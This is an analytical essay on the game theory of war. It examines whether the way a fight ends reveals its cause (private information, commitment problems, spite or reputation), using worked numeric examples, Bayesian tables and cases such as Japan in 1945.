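Suppose some opponents keep their promises even when they would gain by breaking them. B offers A 100 today and 40 tomorrow, but A does not know whether B is one of these opponents. If B breaks its promise, A will get 20 tomorrow instead of 40. A should accept if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that B will keep its promise. At 50%, the offer is worth 100 + 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 20 = 130, the least A should accept. If A initially thinks the chance is below 50%, learning that B is trustworthy could end the fight.

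A would learn little about whether B will keep a settlement from the battles that reveal B's strength. An army can hold its ground whether or not its government honours treaties. A would learn more from a ceasefire or an exchange of prisoners, because each gives B an opportunity to break an agreement. But if B plans to break the final settlement, it has a reason to keep smaller agreements first. Keeping them is convincing only if B would have gained about as much by breaking them as it would by breaking the settlement.

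Learning about B's strength and learning about its trustworthiness can also have opposite effects on whether A accepts an offer. A can expect less from a broken promise if it discovers that B will be stronger tomorrow than it had expected. If A's chance of winning tomorrow falls to 10% instead of 30%, a fight then would be worth nothing to A, and B would give A nothing if it broke its promise. A would then need to be at least 75% sure that B would keep its word, rather than 50%, to accept the same offer.

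## Fighting valued for itself, and what resembles it

Some parties keep fighting because they want to fight, so neither learning more about the opponent nor a guarantee that it will keep an agreement would stop them. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Theorizing about conflict*, attributes the choice between conflict and settlement to preferences, opportunities and perceptions. Private information affects perceptions, and a commitment problem arises from later opportunities to break an agreement, so either can lead to fighting even when no party values it for itself.

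### Wanting the prize is not enough

A party that seems determined to fight may enjoy fighting, want the other side to suffer, or want the prize very badly. Only the first two are preferences for fighting, because a settlement can satisfy a desire for the prize.

In the running example, the prize is worth 100, A has a 60% chance of winning it, and each side loses 10 by fighting, so both would rather accept any split that gives A between 50 and 70 than fight. Suppose the prize becomes ten times as valuable to A, while A's losses from fighting stay the same. Those losses now equal only 1% of the prize, so A will accept no less than 59, instead of 50. If B also values the prize ten times as much, it will let A have no more than 61. The range has shrunk from 20 points to two, but it cannot disappear, because a settlement still saves both sides the losses from fighting. Strong desire for the prize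 can cause a fight only together with something else, such as a disagreement of more than two points about the odds.

Enjoyment of fighting can by itself eliminate the range of settlements that both sides would accept. If A values the act of fighting at e, it will accept no less than 50 + e. If B values it at f, it will accept no less than 30 + f. These demands exceed 100 when e + f is greater than 20, the amount the two sides together lose by fighting. If A values the fight at 15 and B values it at 0, they can still settle. If B instead values it at 6, A needs 65 and B needs 36, so they fight. B's enjoyment is still smaller than its loss from fighting, but A's demand would leave it only 35.

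A taste for fighting can therefore bring a party better terms. *A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences* (2017) adds such tastes to a standard bargaining model in which parties that gain more resources reproduce more. In this model, "irrationally" tough parties get better bargains but also have more wasteful conflict. Critoph's thesis on the economics of conflict (2019) likewise treats a party's willingness to fight, called peaceability, as a separate dimension of conflict.

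### When spite closes the range

Spite works differently, as a short derivation shows, though the result depends on the assumptions and is not an empirical finding. Suppose A and B have complete information, can trust any agreement, and give each other's payoffs a fixed weight relative to their own. Each party's payoff is its share of the prize minus its losses from fighting. A's satisfaction is its own payoff minus *a* times B's payoff, and B's is its own payoff minus *b* times A's payoff.

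Compared with fighting, suppose a settlement gives A an extra g and B an extra h. The two gains add up to the 20 that they save. A prefers the settlement if g is greater than a × h, because A dislikes B's gain. B prefers it if h is greater than b × g. Both conditions can hold only if

g > a × h > a × b × g

which requires a × b to be less than 1. If it is, some division of the 20 always satisfies both. If a × b is greater than 1, none does, and they fight.

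| a | b | a × b | Least A accepts | Most B lets A have | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 70.0 | Settlement |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 56.7 | 63.3 | Settlement |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 63.3 | 70.0 | Settlement |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 63.3 | 64.3 | Settlement |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 60.0 | 60.0 | Both indifferent |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 63.3 | 62.5 | Fight |

Spite on one side is never enough to cause a fight. However much A hates B, if B feels no spite it will concede almost all of the 20 to avoid fighting, and A prefers that to a fight in which it also loses 10. A fight requires both parties to feel some spite, and at least one to care more about the other's loss than about an equal gain of its own. If a and b are both 1, each side cares only about the difference between their payoffs, so their interests are entirely opposed.

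The losses from fighting do not appear in the condition. If a and b are both 2, A loses 10 in a fight but values B's loss of 10 at 20, so A comes out 10 ahead of a 60 to 40 split, and so does B. Doubling both sides' losses would make the fight twice as attractive to each of them. If they were fighting because they enjoyed it, doubling the losses would stop the fight unless together they valued it at more than 40.

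Milder spite changes the terms of a settlement and narrows the range both sides would accept. Without spite, A and B could settle even if their estimates of A's chance differed by almost 20 points. When a and b are both 0.5, the range is less than seven points wide, so their estimates must be closer than that. A mildly spiteful pair may therefore fight over private information for longer than an indifferent pair, and still stop because of what they learn.

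Spite can also affect a decision when the decision-maker doesn't feel it. Lehmann's *Fairness preferences as a cause of inefficient war* models a nation that has suffered, for example, a terrorist attack. Its leader can buy the enemy off or go to war. The leader wants to be re-elected and knows that some voters feel strongly that the nation should hunt the enemy down. These voters object to what the enemy did, so they may lose interest in the war once they think the enemy has suffered enough, whereas the spite in the derivation has no such limit.

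### Valuing a military position

Smith (1998), in *Fighting Battles, Winning Wars*, models war as a series of battles that move the front back and forth at random. According to Slantchev, two fully informed nations in this model can both prefer to fight because they value the forts they hold.

An example, with numbers that are not Smith's, shows how both sides could want a battle. Suppose each side values gaining a fort at 40 and losing one at −10, and has an even chance of winning. If the fighting itself reduces each side's payoff by 10, each can expect a net gain of 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 10 − 10 = 5 from the battle.

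Whether this is a preference for fighting depends on why the forts are valuable. If A and B want the land or the taxes, they could draw lots for a fort and each expect 15 instead of 5. They fight because they have no way to agree on the draw and carry it out, not because they value fighting. If they value having captured the fort, a draw cannot replace the battle. A party that values military position for its own sake is close to one that enjoys fighting.

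### How such fights end

Smith's nations often surrender once the war turns against them, before they have lost everything. In *Moving Forward vs. Inflicting Costs in a Random-Walk Model of War*, Nakao (2019) describes this as a threshold number of forts. A side fights while it holds more than that number and surrenders when it holds fewer. In Nakao's example, two evenly matched sides start with six forts each. Victory is worth 200, and every period of fighting costs each side 1. In each period, each side has a one in four chance of taking a fort, and half the time neither does. In one equilibrium, each side is prepared to lose five forts before it surrenders, and the war lasts 50 periods on average.

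If each period cost 4 instead, Nakao's formula implies that the two sides together would be prepared to lose only five forts rather than ten. If one side surrendered after losing two and the other after losing three, the war would last 12 periods on average. The winning side can also raise the loser's costs by switching from capturing forts to punishing it. In the original example, a side that would normally surrender with one fort left will surrender with two if each period of punishment costs it more than about 3.1.

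In Nakao's model, the two sides want to win but do not value fighting for itself, and they cannot negotiate. The model still shows that a losing side can surrender after a series of defeats without having learned anything about its opponent. Both sides know the odds of each battle from the start, and the defeats change only how many forts the loser has left.

Fights that a party enjoys can end when the enjoyment fades or costs rise. Suppose each round costs each side 3, and A values the enjoyment of the first round at 9 and of each later round at 1 less than the one before. The first three rounds are worth 9, 8 and 7 to A, each more than the joint cost of 6. The fourth is worth exactly 6, so A and B have no reason to fight it and can settle. If A's enjoyment stayed at 9, the fight would end once the joint cost of a round rose above 9, for example because both sides had used up their cheapest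 weapons.

Exhaustion stops a fight without making either side prefer peace. A party that has run out of soldiers or money may fight again as soon as it recovers. In the derivation, a fight between two strongly spiteful parties ends only through exhaustion or the removal of one side, because higher costs make the fight more attractive. Spite may fade as the other side's losses mount, but the derivation treats a and b as fixed.

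Removing the opponent ends any fight, but what happens next may depend on why the other party was fighting. A party that wanted that particular opponent to suffer has got what it wanted, while one that enjoys fighting has a reason to look for another opponent.

### Fighting for fear of a worse settlement

*The Power to Hurt* (Slantchev 2003) shows that two parties can fight for a long time even when both have complete information and neither gains anything from fighting. In the model, two states take turns proposing how to divide a flow of benefits. After each refusal, both decide whether to attack. If neither does, the existing division continues for another period. Peace is possible from the start, and in each decision about whether to attack, both states do best if neither attacks.

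Suppose A and B divide benefits of 100 each period, with 60 now going to A and 40 to B. A can secure at least 20 a period whatever B does, and B can secure at least 10 whatever A does. Both value next period's benefits at 98% of this period's. Slantchev's formulas then allow many settlements, giving A from about 40 to about 75. A would accept 40 if it expected any refusal to lead to an attack, followed by the same terms.

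Now suppose both expect that whoever first stops fighting or makes a serious offer will have to accept its own worst settlement, which is 40 for A or 25 for B. They can fight for 19 periods, receiving nothing, and then return to the original 60 to 40 split. Discounted for the delay, this is worth about 41 a period to A and 27 to B. Each does slightly better by fighting on than by stopping alone, although both would do much better if they stopped together.

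These fights resemble fights between parties that enjoy fighting. Neither side makes a serious offer or learns anything, and they may end up with the same division they had before. More frequent offers remove the delay when only costs are private, but not here, because they also reduce the cost of each period of fighting.

Slantchev distinguishes the ability to bear costs from the ability to impose them. If A could secure 30 under attack instead of 20, its worst settlement would rise from about 40 to 45. If it could hold B to nothing instead of 10, its best settlement would rise from about 75 to 80. He argues that losing the ability to impose costs is a major reason to stop fighting. About 400,000 French soldiers were killed or wounded defending Verdun in 1916, but in 1940 France gave up Paris after 90,000 dead and 250,000 wounded. Slantchev attributes the difference to the damage the German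 attack of 1940 did to both the French high command and France's ability to hurt Germany.

He also uses the Vietnam War as an illustration. Under President Johnson, neither the United States nor North Vietnam seriously tried to negotiate, because each thought that ending the war early would give the other an advantage. North Vietnam could not defeat the American army, but it could keep inflicting losses until the American public turned against the war. The case fits the model, but the lack of serious offers also fits Fearon's ratchet effect, in which the parties do have something to learn.

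Slantchev acknowledges that the model is hard to test because it allows so many equilibria, both peaceful and violent. The explanation also depends on threats based on what each side did earlier, and he excludes such threats from his model of convergence. Two parties stuck in this fight would both gain by agreeing to ignore who stopped first, and the model does not explain why they fail to do so. Slantchev suggests that in practice a state may fear that the other side will take an offer as a sign of weakness. But an offer can reveal weakness only if the other side was unsure of the state's strength, so this explanation again relies on private information.

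The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* lists miscoordination as a cause of conflict separate from information and commitment problems. The fights Slantchev describes seem to be cases of miscoordination, since each side's strategy is a sensible response to the other's but the combination is bad for both.

Houba and Wen (2006), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model with Different Time Preferences*, correct part of Slantchev's analysis. When one party is less patient than the other, its worst settlement can be worse than he calculated. If anything, this strengthens the threat behind the fighting. They do not dispute that the model has many equilibria.

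They also show that a delay in reaching agreement need not be wasteful. Suppose A values next period's benefits at 90% of this period's and B at 99%. If they keep the 60 to 40 division for ten periods and then give A only 30 permanently, the arrangement is worth about 49.5 a period to A and 67 to B. These add up to more than 100, so no permanent split agreed at the start could give both as much. A, which is less patient, gets more early on, and B gets more later. Houba and Wen (2011) point out in *Extreme equilibria in the negotiation model with different time preferences* that this contradicts the assumption behind Hicks's paradox that delay must waste something. In this example, though, A and B are at peace during the delay. It explains why a long delay might suit both sides, but not why they would fight during it.

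### Fighting with later opponents in mind

A party may also fight on because others are watching. Suppose A expects to face four more opponents after B, and each will demand 6 more from A if it sees A settle now. A would then lose 24 in later disputes by settling, so the least it would accept from B rises from 50 to 74. B will concede at most 70, so A fights on, just as it would if it enjoyed fighting and valued it at 24.

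A can behave this way even if A and B know everything about each other, because A's later opponents are still unsure how resolute it is. The fight therefore still depends on private information, but nothing A learns about B will make it stop. A could settle if it had no later opponents, if they could not see the terms, if they had already seen enough to be convinced, or if the terms let A claim that it had not given in.

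In Slantchev's account of Vietnam, the American administration believed it could not leave because unchecked Communist aggression would encourage similar movements elsewhere. It also worried about its standing with its European allies. President Nixon thought that quitting unconditionally might ruin his reputation and bring down the government in Saigon, and he described the 1973 treaty as "peace with honor". This is evidence of what American leaders believed, but it does not show that other movements would have been encouraged, or that the leaders cared more about reputation than about the terms in Vietnam itself.

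### Fighting on without learning

A party may also fail to take in the evidence from the battles. Its estimate of its chances of winning then hardly changes, but to outsiders it seems to know that it is losing and to prefer fighting anyway.

This need not be irrational if the two sides can start from different beliefs, as in Smith and Stam's approach. In the earlier example, A held its initial view as firmly as if it had already seen ten battles, and five wins in the next ten lowered its estimate from 70% to 60%. If A had held that view as firmly as if it had already seen a hundred battles, the same results would have lowered its estimate only to 68%. An observer who assumed that ten battles were enough to change A's mind would wrongly conclude that A did not care about the odds.

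Japan in 1945 is a harder case. By early summer, few of its leaders thought they could prevent an Allied victory. But the army still had over two million men under arms, and army leaders wanted to fight an invasion of the home islands, hoping to inflict enough losses to win better terms. Their plan relied on the power to hurt, so knowing that they would lose the war was not enough reason to stop. They also had to learn that they could not inflict enough losses to win those terms.

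After the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, Japan's military leaders refused to convene the Supreme Council, and the army claimed that the bomb was an unusually powerful conventional one. The leaders agreed to discuss surrender only after the Soviet Union declared war three days later. Slantchev thinks that the Soviet attack and the rapid collapse of Japan's army in Manchuria convinced even the most determined leaders that their hopes were unrealistic. Nakao cites the same surrender as an example of punishment, because the United States blockaded and bombed Japan once the United States was close to winning. But Nakao warns that an overwhelming military advantage may explain both why a side punishes its enemy and why the enemy gives in.

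Members of the same government also learned at different times. The foreign minister, Togo, had been looking for a way to end the war since late spring, but the war minister, Anami, and the army's chief of staff could block a decision. Anami first said he was confident about a decisive battle at home. He then admitted that by calculation Japan had no chance of winning, but still concluded it had to fight on to save the Japanese race. His initial confidence suggests he had not accepted the evidence, but after his admission, something other than a mistaken estimate must have kept him in favour of fighting.

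## Does the ending of a fight identify its cause?

Anami wanted to fight on after admitting that Japan had no chance of winning, so a mistaken estimate of the odds probably does not explain his choice. This reasoning infers why a party fights from what it does after learning the odds. A cause here means anything without which the fight would not have happened. Private information caused a fight if A and B would have settled under complete information. A commitment problem caused it if they would have settled with binding promises. A preference for fighting caused it if they would have settled had each cared only about its share of the prize and its own losses.

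### The two arguments

The first argument starts from a party that stopped:

1. A learned B's type during the fight.
2. B's type was what A had needed to know in order to settle.
3. A stopped because of what it had learned, not because of exhaustion or a change on the battlefield.
4. The settlement needed no means of enforcement that A and B had lacked at the start.
5. A fight ends when its cause disappears.
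6. Therefore, private information caused the fight.

The second argument starts from a party that continued:

1. A learned B's type during the fight.
2. A had nothing else to learn that would have led to a settlement.
3. There were terms that would have left both sides better off than fighting on, and A was free to accept them.
4. A continued for the same reason that it started.
5. Therefore, a commitment problem or a preference for fighting caused the fight.

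To choose between the two causes in the second conclusion, an observer has to know whether anyone could have enforced the terms. If someone could have, A refused a deal it should have wanted, which suggests that A preferred to fight. If no one could have, a commitment problem is enough to explain why A kept fighting.

Both arguments assume that a fight's ending is connected to its cause. Leventoğlu and Slantchev take this assumption from the historian Geoffrey Blainey, and they object to theories that do not explain how fighting removes the cause of a war.

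This is a reasonable demand to make of a theory, but a war can end while its cause remains. In the earlier example, A put its chance of winning at 60% and B put A's chance at 30%, so with costs of 10 each they fought. If shortages then raise each side's cost to 16, A will accept 44 and B will accept 54, so they can settle even though neither has changed its estimate and the private information that caused the fight remains.

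### Evidence that a party learned

The observer cannot treat the stop itself as proof that A learned, because the first argument would then be partly circular. Evidence of A's beliefs has to come from elsewhere, such as A's internal documents. Powell uses such evidence for Britain before the Second World War. Shortly after Germany annexed Austria, Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the Foreign Office, thought this might be the first step in an expansion eastwards but warned against rushing to conclusions. A few days before the war began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote to the prime minister that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East, "I don't see any way of accommodating him". These statements are evidence, independent of Britain's decision to fight, that British views changed.

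Even when A has clearly learned from fighting, it may be less certain than before. Fey points out that a party that is almost sure of winning can become less sure after unexpected bad news. Suppose A starts out 95% sure that B is weak, and would win 80% of battles against a weak B but only 20% against a strong one. If A loses a battle, it becomes 83% sure that B is weak, and if it loses another, 54%. A has learned a great deal, but now has almost no idea which type it is facing. If it fights on to find out, private information is still a good explanation for the fighting.

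The party that learns may also not be the one whose decision ends the fight. In Powell's and Slantchev's models of learning, B knows its own type from the start and stops because A's offer has improved. An observer who studied only B would see that it stopped without learning anything, and might wrongly rule out private information as the cause. The first premise therefore has to apply to either party, not only to the one that accepts the final offer.

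### Learning about strength but not about peace

After ten battles, a party may know exactly how strong its opponent is but not whether the opponent would keep an agreement, which is what it most needs to know. *Knowing Your Enemy*, a study of civil wars, argues that combatants' perceptions of their adversaries significantly affect how severe a commitment problem is. Interactions between groups give each side information about the other and about the risks of signing a peace settlement.

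If A fights on for that reason, the second argument attributes the fight to a commitment problem or a preference for fighting. Calling it a commitment problem would be partly right, because a binding promise would end the fight. But if B is trustworthy, better information about B would end it too. The second premise fails because A learned about B's army but also needed to learn about B's honesty.

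Another hard case is a party that learns its opponent is weak and keeps fighting for better terms. Fey traces the underlying idea to political scientist Donald Wittman, who argued in 1979 that when one side becomes more likely to win, it demands more and its opponent demands less. These changes may cancel out, so a better chance of victory for one side does not necessarily bring a settlement closer.

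Suppose A again starts by putting its chance of winning at 60%, while B puts A's chance at 30%. A then wins several battles. It raises its estimate to 80% and now demands 70, while B raises its estimate to 55% and will concede up to 65. Both have learned that A is stronger than they thought, and their disagreement has fallen from 30 points to 25. They still cannot settle, because that disagreement exceeds their combined costs of 20. A would stop fighting if B's estimate came within 20 points of its own, but it looks like a party that wants to continue despite having learned that it is winning.

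In the model by Krainin and colleagues, early failures can make a government more optimistic about its chances, though an observer might expect the opposite. To judge whether A has learned enough to settle, the observer has to know both how much evidence there was and what it implied.

### When the lesson and the damage arrive together

A lost battle can show A that B is strong and also destroy part of A's army. If A then settles, the reason could be either what it learned or what it lost. Leventoğlu and Slantchev's examples of surprise attacks that ended wars include two such defeats. Sparta's destruction of the Athenian fleet at Aegospotami ended the Peloponnesian War. Israel's crossing of the Suez Canal in 1973 led to the encirclement of an Egyptian army and ended the Yom Kippur War. Both attacks revealed what the attacker could do, but they also left the defender in a much worse position.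 Losing its fleet gave Athens a reason to settle even if the defeat did not change its opinion of Spartan seamanship.

Fey's model, in which A sees the result of one skirmish before making a final demand, can separate the two effects. In an extended version, the losing side's chance of winning the war also falls by a fixed fraction. With a prize of 100 and costs of 10 each, the risk of war works out as follows:

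| What happens before A makes its demand | Chance of settlement | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| No skirmish | 20% | 80% |
| A loses a skirmish that only provides information | 16% | 84% |
| A loses a skirmish that also cuts its chance of winning by a fifth | 25% | 75% |

The information alone makes a settlement less likely. The damage more than offsets this, because it reduces the differences between B's possible types relative to the costs of fighting, so A has less to gain from a risky demand. If A and B settle after the third kind of skirmish, an observer could truthfully report that A fought, learned that it was weaker than it had thought, and stopped. But the lesson by itself would have made the settlement less likely. (These figures use Fey's formula for the risk of war. The simpler condition he derives from it contains an algebraic slip, and would imply that the damage offsets the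 lesson only when it reaches a fifth. The formula puts the point at about a tenth.)

Learning from other countries' wars avoids this problem. Fey notes that European countries sent military observers to the American Civil War, and that the air battles in Lebanon in 1982 provided information about how American and Soviet aircraft compared. A country that changes its estimate after such a report has lost none of its own soldiers or aircraft. If A settles soon after such a report, exhaustion and battlefield losses are much weaker explanations than they would be after a defeat.

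A war can also end without the sides learning anything from the fighting. In Leventoğlu and Slantchev's example of a war between fully informed sides, fighting destroys so much that peace becomes possible after 12 battles. An observer who assumed that the sides had learned something from those battles would wrongly attribute the war to private information.

### Terms that a party could not take

Powell points out that in the standard models of private information, a fully informed party would always rather satisfy its opponent than fight, however large the concession. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 100, fighting costs each of them 10, and everyone knows that A has a 90% chance of winning. A will settle for 80. This leaves B with only 20, but B's expected payoff from fighting is zero. Once B knows exactly what would satisfy A, private information can't explain a refusal.

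Britain refused in 1939, and Powell concludes that Britain and Germany appear to have been types that would have fought each other even without uncertainty. This supports the second argument, but Halifax's letter does not show which of the remaining causes applied. Halifax may have thought any promise from Hitler would be worthless, or he may have objected to German control of the East on any terms.

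The reason the Allies kept fighting is clearer for the later part of the war. From January 1943, they demanded unconditional surrender and made no serious offers, although they had learned a great deal about German strength by then. Fearon attributes this largely to a commitment problem, as the Allies believed that nobody could enforce a deal with Hitler.

Continuing is harder to interpret than stopping because either side can keep a fight going, while ending it usually requires both. Suppose A has learned B's strength and offers terms that would satisfy a fully informed B. B overestimates its own chances, so it rejects the terms and attacks. A keeps fighting after learning B's strength, but only because B is still misinformed. An observer should therefore find out who refused the last reasonable offer before asking why A is still fighting.

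A may also have given up its freedom to stop. Krainin and colleagues find that a government can gain by committing itself in advance to continue a war that will later be wasteful. If A has done this, its decision to fight on reflects what it expected when it made the commitment, and may be weak evidence of what it now wants.

Even when A is free to stop, the second argument leaves out some reasons for continuing. A may be worried about its reputation with later opponents, or each side may fear that stopping first would bring it a worse settlement. Powell mentions the latter explanation, which is based on poor coordination, and says that Fearon suggested it to him. He considers it weak unless a theory can also explain why the parties do not switch to a peaceful arrangement that both prefer. That is a fair objection to it as a general explanation of war, but it does not help an observer decide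 whether two particular parties are stuck in this way.

Enforcement also poses a problem for the first argument. Suppose peacekeepers arrive in the same month that A discovers B's strength, and the war ends. The discovery explains the ending if A would have settled without the peacekeepers, while their guarantee explains it if A would have settled with them there, whatever it had learned about B. Both may also have been necessary.

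### Reasons that appear during the fight

The last premise of each argument connects the end of the fight to its beginning. Fearon credits Wagner with observing how this connection can fail. Suppose A attacks because it suspects that B is bluffing and will not fight. Once B fires back, A knows that B will fight. If that was A's only uncertainty, the war should last about a day. If it lasts longer, A must have some other reason to continue, such as doubt about how long B can hold out. Private information may explain both why the war started and why it continued, but A was unsure of different things at each stage.

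Fighting can also create a new reason to fight. In the Dollar Auction, a game the economist Martin Shubik introduced in 1971, two players bid for a dollar. The higher bidder wins it, but both have to pay what they bid. Suppose A has bid 95 cents and B has bid a dollar. If A quits, it loses 95 cents. If A bids $1.05 and B then quits, A loses only 5 cents. Both players entered the auction to win a dollar cheaply, but now they keep bidding to avoid losing what they have already bid.

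Leventoğlu and Slantchev report that players in experiments often escalate their bids, sometimes above a dollar. A theoretical analysis of the game with limited budgets found that fully informed, rational players would not escalate, because the first bid would be high enough to make the other player give up. Many analysts have therefore treated similar escalation in war as irrational. Leventoğlu and Slantchev disagree, because rational parties in their model can lose more than the prize is worth. So an observer cannot conclude that a party enjoys fighting or has failed to learn just because it has lost more than it could ever win.

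Spite may also develop during a fight. Suppose A and B begin with no ill will and fight only because their estimates of A's chance of winning differ by 30 percentage points. Their estimates converge as they fight, but the deaths on both sides make each of them care 1.2 times as much about the other's loss as about its own gain. By the condition derived earlier, no division can now satisfy both. The second argument would imply that a preference for fighting caused the war. That preference explains why they kept fighting, but they would never have fought without the original disagreement.

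Some fights also have more than one cause from the beginning. In the earlier example, B might be rising or stable, and A fights if it thinks the chance that B is rising is above 50%. Suppose B is stable, and A learns this during the fight and settles. If A had known this at the start, it would have accepted 70 of the first day's prize instead of fighting. A binding promise would also have prevented the fight. B could have guaranteed A a total of 140 of the 200 at stake, more than the 130 A expected from fighting. B would have kept 60, more than the 50 it expected from fighting.

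The first argument identifies only one of these two causes, which matters to an outsider who wants to prevent the next fight. Fearon suggests that if both sides are too optimistic, a third party may help most by providing better military analysis. If one side fears that its opponent will exploit an agreement, a third party could guarantee the agreement instead. In this example, either remedy would have worked.

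### The inference as a calculation

Since every premise can fail, the ending of a fight can at most make some causes more probable than others. Bayes' rule shows by how much. The numbers that follow are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

Suppose an observer assumes that a fight between A and B has only one cause, and initially thinks that private information, a commitment problem and a preference for fighting are equally likely. A then learns B's type. The chance that A stops soon afterward is 85% if private information caused the fight, 25% if a commitment problem did and 10% if A has a preference for fighting. The last two chances are above zero because A could stop for other reasons, such as exhaustion.

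| Cause | Before | Chance of stopping soon | If A stops | If A continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | 33% | 85% | 71% | 8% |
| Commitment problem | 33% | 25% | 21% | 42% |
| Preference for fighting | 33% | 10% | 8% | 50% |

Because the three causes start out equally likely, the observer can find the probability of each by dividing the chance that A stops under that cause by the sum of all three chances. If A stops, the probability of private information is 85/(85 + 25 + 10), or 71%. If A continues, the chances of continuing are 15%, 75% and 90%, so the probability of private information falls to 15/(15 + 75 + 90), or 8%.

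In this example, a stop multiplies the odds of private information against a commitment problem by 85/25, or 3.4. Continuation multiplies the odds of a commitment problem against private information by 75/15, or 5. So A's behaviour is fairly good evidence about whether private information was the cause. But continuation multiplies the odds of a preference for fighting against a commitment problem by only 90/75, or 1.2, so it does little to distinguish those two causes.

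The conclusion also depends on the starting probabilities. Suppose the observer initially assigns 70% to a commitment problem, 20% to private information and 10% to a preference for fighting. If A stops soon after learning, these become 49%, 48% and 3%, so a commitment problem is still slightly more likely than private information.

The starting probability that private information caused a fight should be the share of fights that would not have happened without it. That share may be much smaller than the share in which somebody was unsure of something. Leventoğlu and Slantchev observe that uncertainty is present in almost all crises, but only a few of them become wars. The fact that uncertainty is common is therefore not enough reason to set the starting probability high.

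The chances of stopping also depend on the kind of fight. Fearon and Jin showed that an insurgency over private information can last for years, so a government may learn something important and still be far from settling. If this reduces the 85% chance of stopping to 30%, then with equal starting probabilities, a stop raises the probability of private information only to 46%, and continuation lowers it only to 30%. The observer therefore learns very little from either outcome.

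Damage weakens the evidence in a different way. Suppose the battle that revealed B's type also destroyed much of A's army, so that the chance of the fighting stopping is 90% if private information caused it, 60% if a commitment problem did, and 40% if a preference for fighting did. After a stop, the probabilities of these causes are 47%, 32% and 21%, respectively. Private information is still the most likely cause, but the other two together are now slightly more likely.

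So far the observer has known that A learned, but usually an observer knows only that A saw enough evidence to learn from. A fourth possibility is then that A was fighting because of a mistaken estimate and failed to correct it. Suppose all four possibilities are equally likely at the start, and that a party that fails to learn has a 10% chance of stopping soon after the evidence appears.

| Cause | If A stops | If A continues |
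|---|---|---|
| Private information, and A learned | 65% | 6% |
| Commitment problem | 19% | 28% |
| Preference for fighting | 8% | 33% |
| Failure to learn | 8% | 33% |

Going from three possible causes to four weakens the second argument much more than the first. If the fighting stops, the probability that private information was the cause falls only from 71% to 65%. If it continues, the probability that the cause was either a commitment problem or a preference for fighting falls from 92% to 61%, and there is a one in three chance that A would have settled if it had understood the evidence.

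Watching A ignore more evidence does not help distinguish a preference for fighting from a failure to learn. Suppose A continues after three separate battles, each of which should have been enough to make it settle, and the chances in the table apply independently each time. The probability of a commitment problem falls to 22%, while a preference for fighting and a failure to learn each rise to 39%. Those two stay equal however many times A continues, because they make continuing equally likely. The three observations are probably not independent, since whatever led A to ignore the first battle may also lead it to ignore the next two. The later battles may therefore add little to what the first one showed.

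The calculation also assumes that a fight has one cause. In the model by Wolford and colleagues, a war that involves both private information and a commitment problem does not follow the pattern of a war that involves only one of them. A more realistic table would therefore include combinations of causes, and the observer would have to estimate a chance of stopping for each.

### Observations that separate the causes

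Three other kinds of evidence can help identify the cause of a fight when the decision to stop or continue does not. The table gives the simplest prediction for each cause.

| Cause | Terms of the settlement | Serious offers | Conduct once the opponent can do no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | A new division that reflects what the parties learned | Improve as the parties learn | A takes its share and stops |
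| Commitment problem | Limits on what B can do later, or a guarantee | Begin when someone can enforce them or power stops shifting | A stops if B cannot recover |
| Preference for fighting | Losses for B that bring A no material gain | A refuses terms better than it could win | A goes on harming B or looks for another fight |
| Failure to learn | Close to terms A could have had much earlier | A refuses terms that the evidence favours | A takes its share and stops |

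The most informative comparison is between the final terms and those A refused earlier. Suppose B offered A 45 before the war, A refused, and A accepts 45 after ten battles. A change in A's beliefs is the best explanation if the armies are about where they started, neither side is close to exhaustion, and nobody has provided a guarantee. If A accepts 45 only after B dismantles its weapons factories, A was probably more worried about what B would do later.

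Guarantees are weaker evidence of a commitment problem when a party gives up little to get them, because even a party that trusts its opponent may ask for them. An observer would learn more if A had already refused the same division without a guarantee. An outsider could also test the two explanations by first giving both sides a credible assessment of their strength, and then offering to enforce an agreement. If they settle after the assessment, private information was probably the main obstacle. If they settle only after the offer of enforcement, a commitment problem was probably at least part of the obstacle.

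The date of the first serious offer can help identify a fight's cause if the offer closely follows an event that would matter under only one explanation, such as an informative report or the arrival of a guarantor. A long period without serious offers is harder to interpret, because it could come from a commitment problem alone or from the ratchet effect, in which A also has something to learn.

Early offers may distinguish a fight caused by uncertainty about the opponent from one caused only by a commitment problem. Fearon considers adding to his ratchet-effect model a third type of B, which would certainly lose if it fought. A can make an initial offer that only this type accepts. If B refuses, A makes no more serious offers until it is ready to satisfy the strong type. So a serious offer at the start, followed by a long period without serious offers and then a much better offer, suggests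 that A was unsure of B's type. In a fight caused only by a commitment problem, A already knows B's type and has no reason to make the first offer. Fearon conjectures, but had not proved, that the pattern would also appear with many types.

The observer also has to judge which offers were serious. Fearon notes that when both sides are too optimistic, each thinks its own offers are serious and the other's are not. Refusing an offer may not show that a side is strong or wants to fight. In a version of Fey's model with two rounds of bargaining, B can accept A's first offer and end the dispute before a skirmish gives A any information. Every type of B refuses, including those with the most to fear from the skirmish, because A does best by making a first offer that none of them will accept.

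**Conduct once the opponent can do no harm** is the best evidence for distinguishing a preference for fighting from a commitment problem. The decision to continue fighting hardly separates them. In the earlier example with three causes, after A continued, the probabilities were 8% for private information, 42% for a commitment problem and 50% for a preference for fighting. A eventually wins, and B can no longer resist or recover. Suppose there is a 90% chance that A then leaves B alone if private information or a commitment problem caused the fight, but only a 20% chance if A has a preference for fighting. If A leaves B alone, the probability of a commitment problem rises to 68% and that of a preference for fighting falls to 18%. If A goes on harming B, the probability of a preference for fighting rises to 89%.

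An observer who sees A leave B alone cannot tell a commitment problem from a failure to learn, since A would have no reason to go on harming B in either case. If all four causes are included and a party that failed to learn has the same 90% chance of leaving B alone, the probability after this observation is 45% for a failure to learn and 37.5% for a commitment problem. To distinguish them, the observer would have to look back at the offers. If A had refused a generous settlement that a reliable outsider was willing to enforce, a failure to learn would be the better explanation.

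The opponent must also be permanently harmless. If B could rearm within a few years, A may destroy its factories because it fears the next war, not because it wants B to suffer. Harm to people who could never have fought is better evidence of spite, although A might inflict it to frighten later opponents. But a party that enjoys fighting may leave a defeated opponent alone because there is nobody left to fight. To identify that motive, we would have to see whether A soon starts a fight with someone else who can resist.

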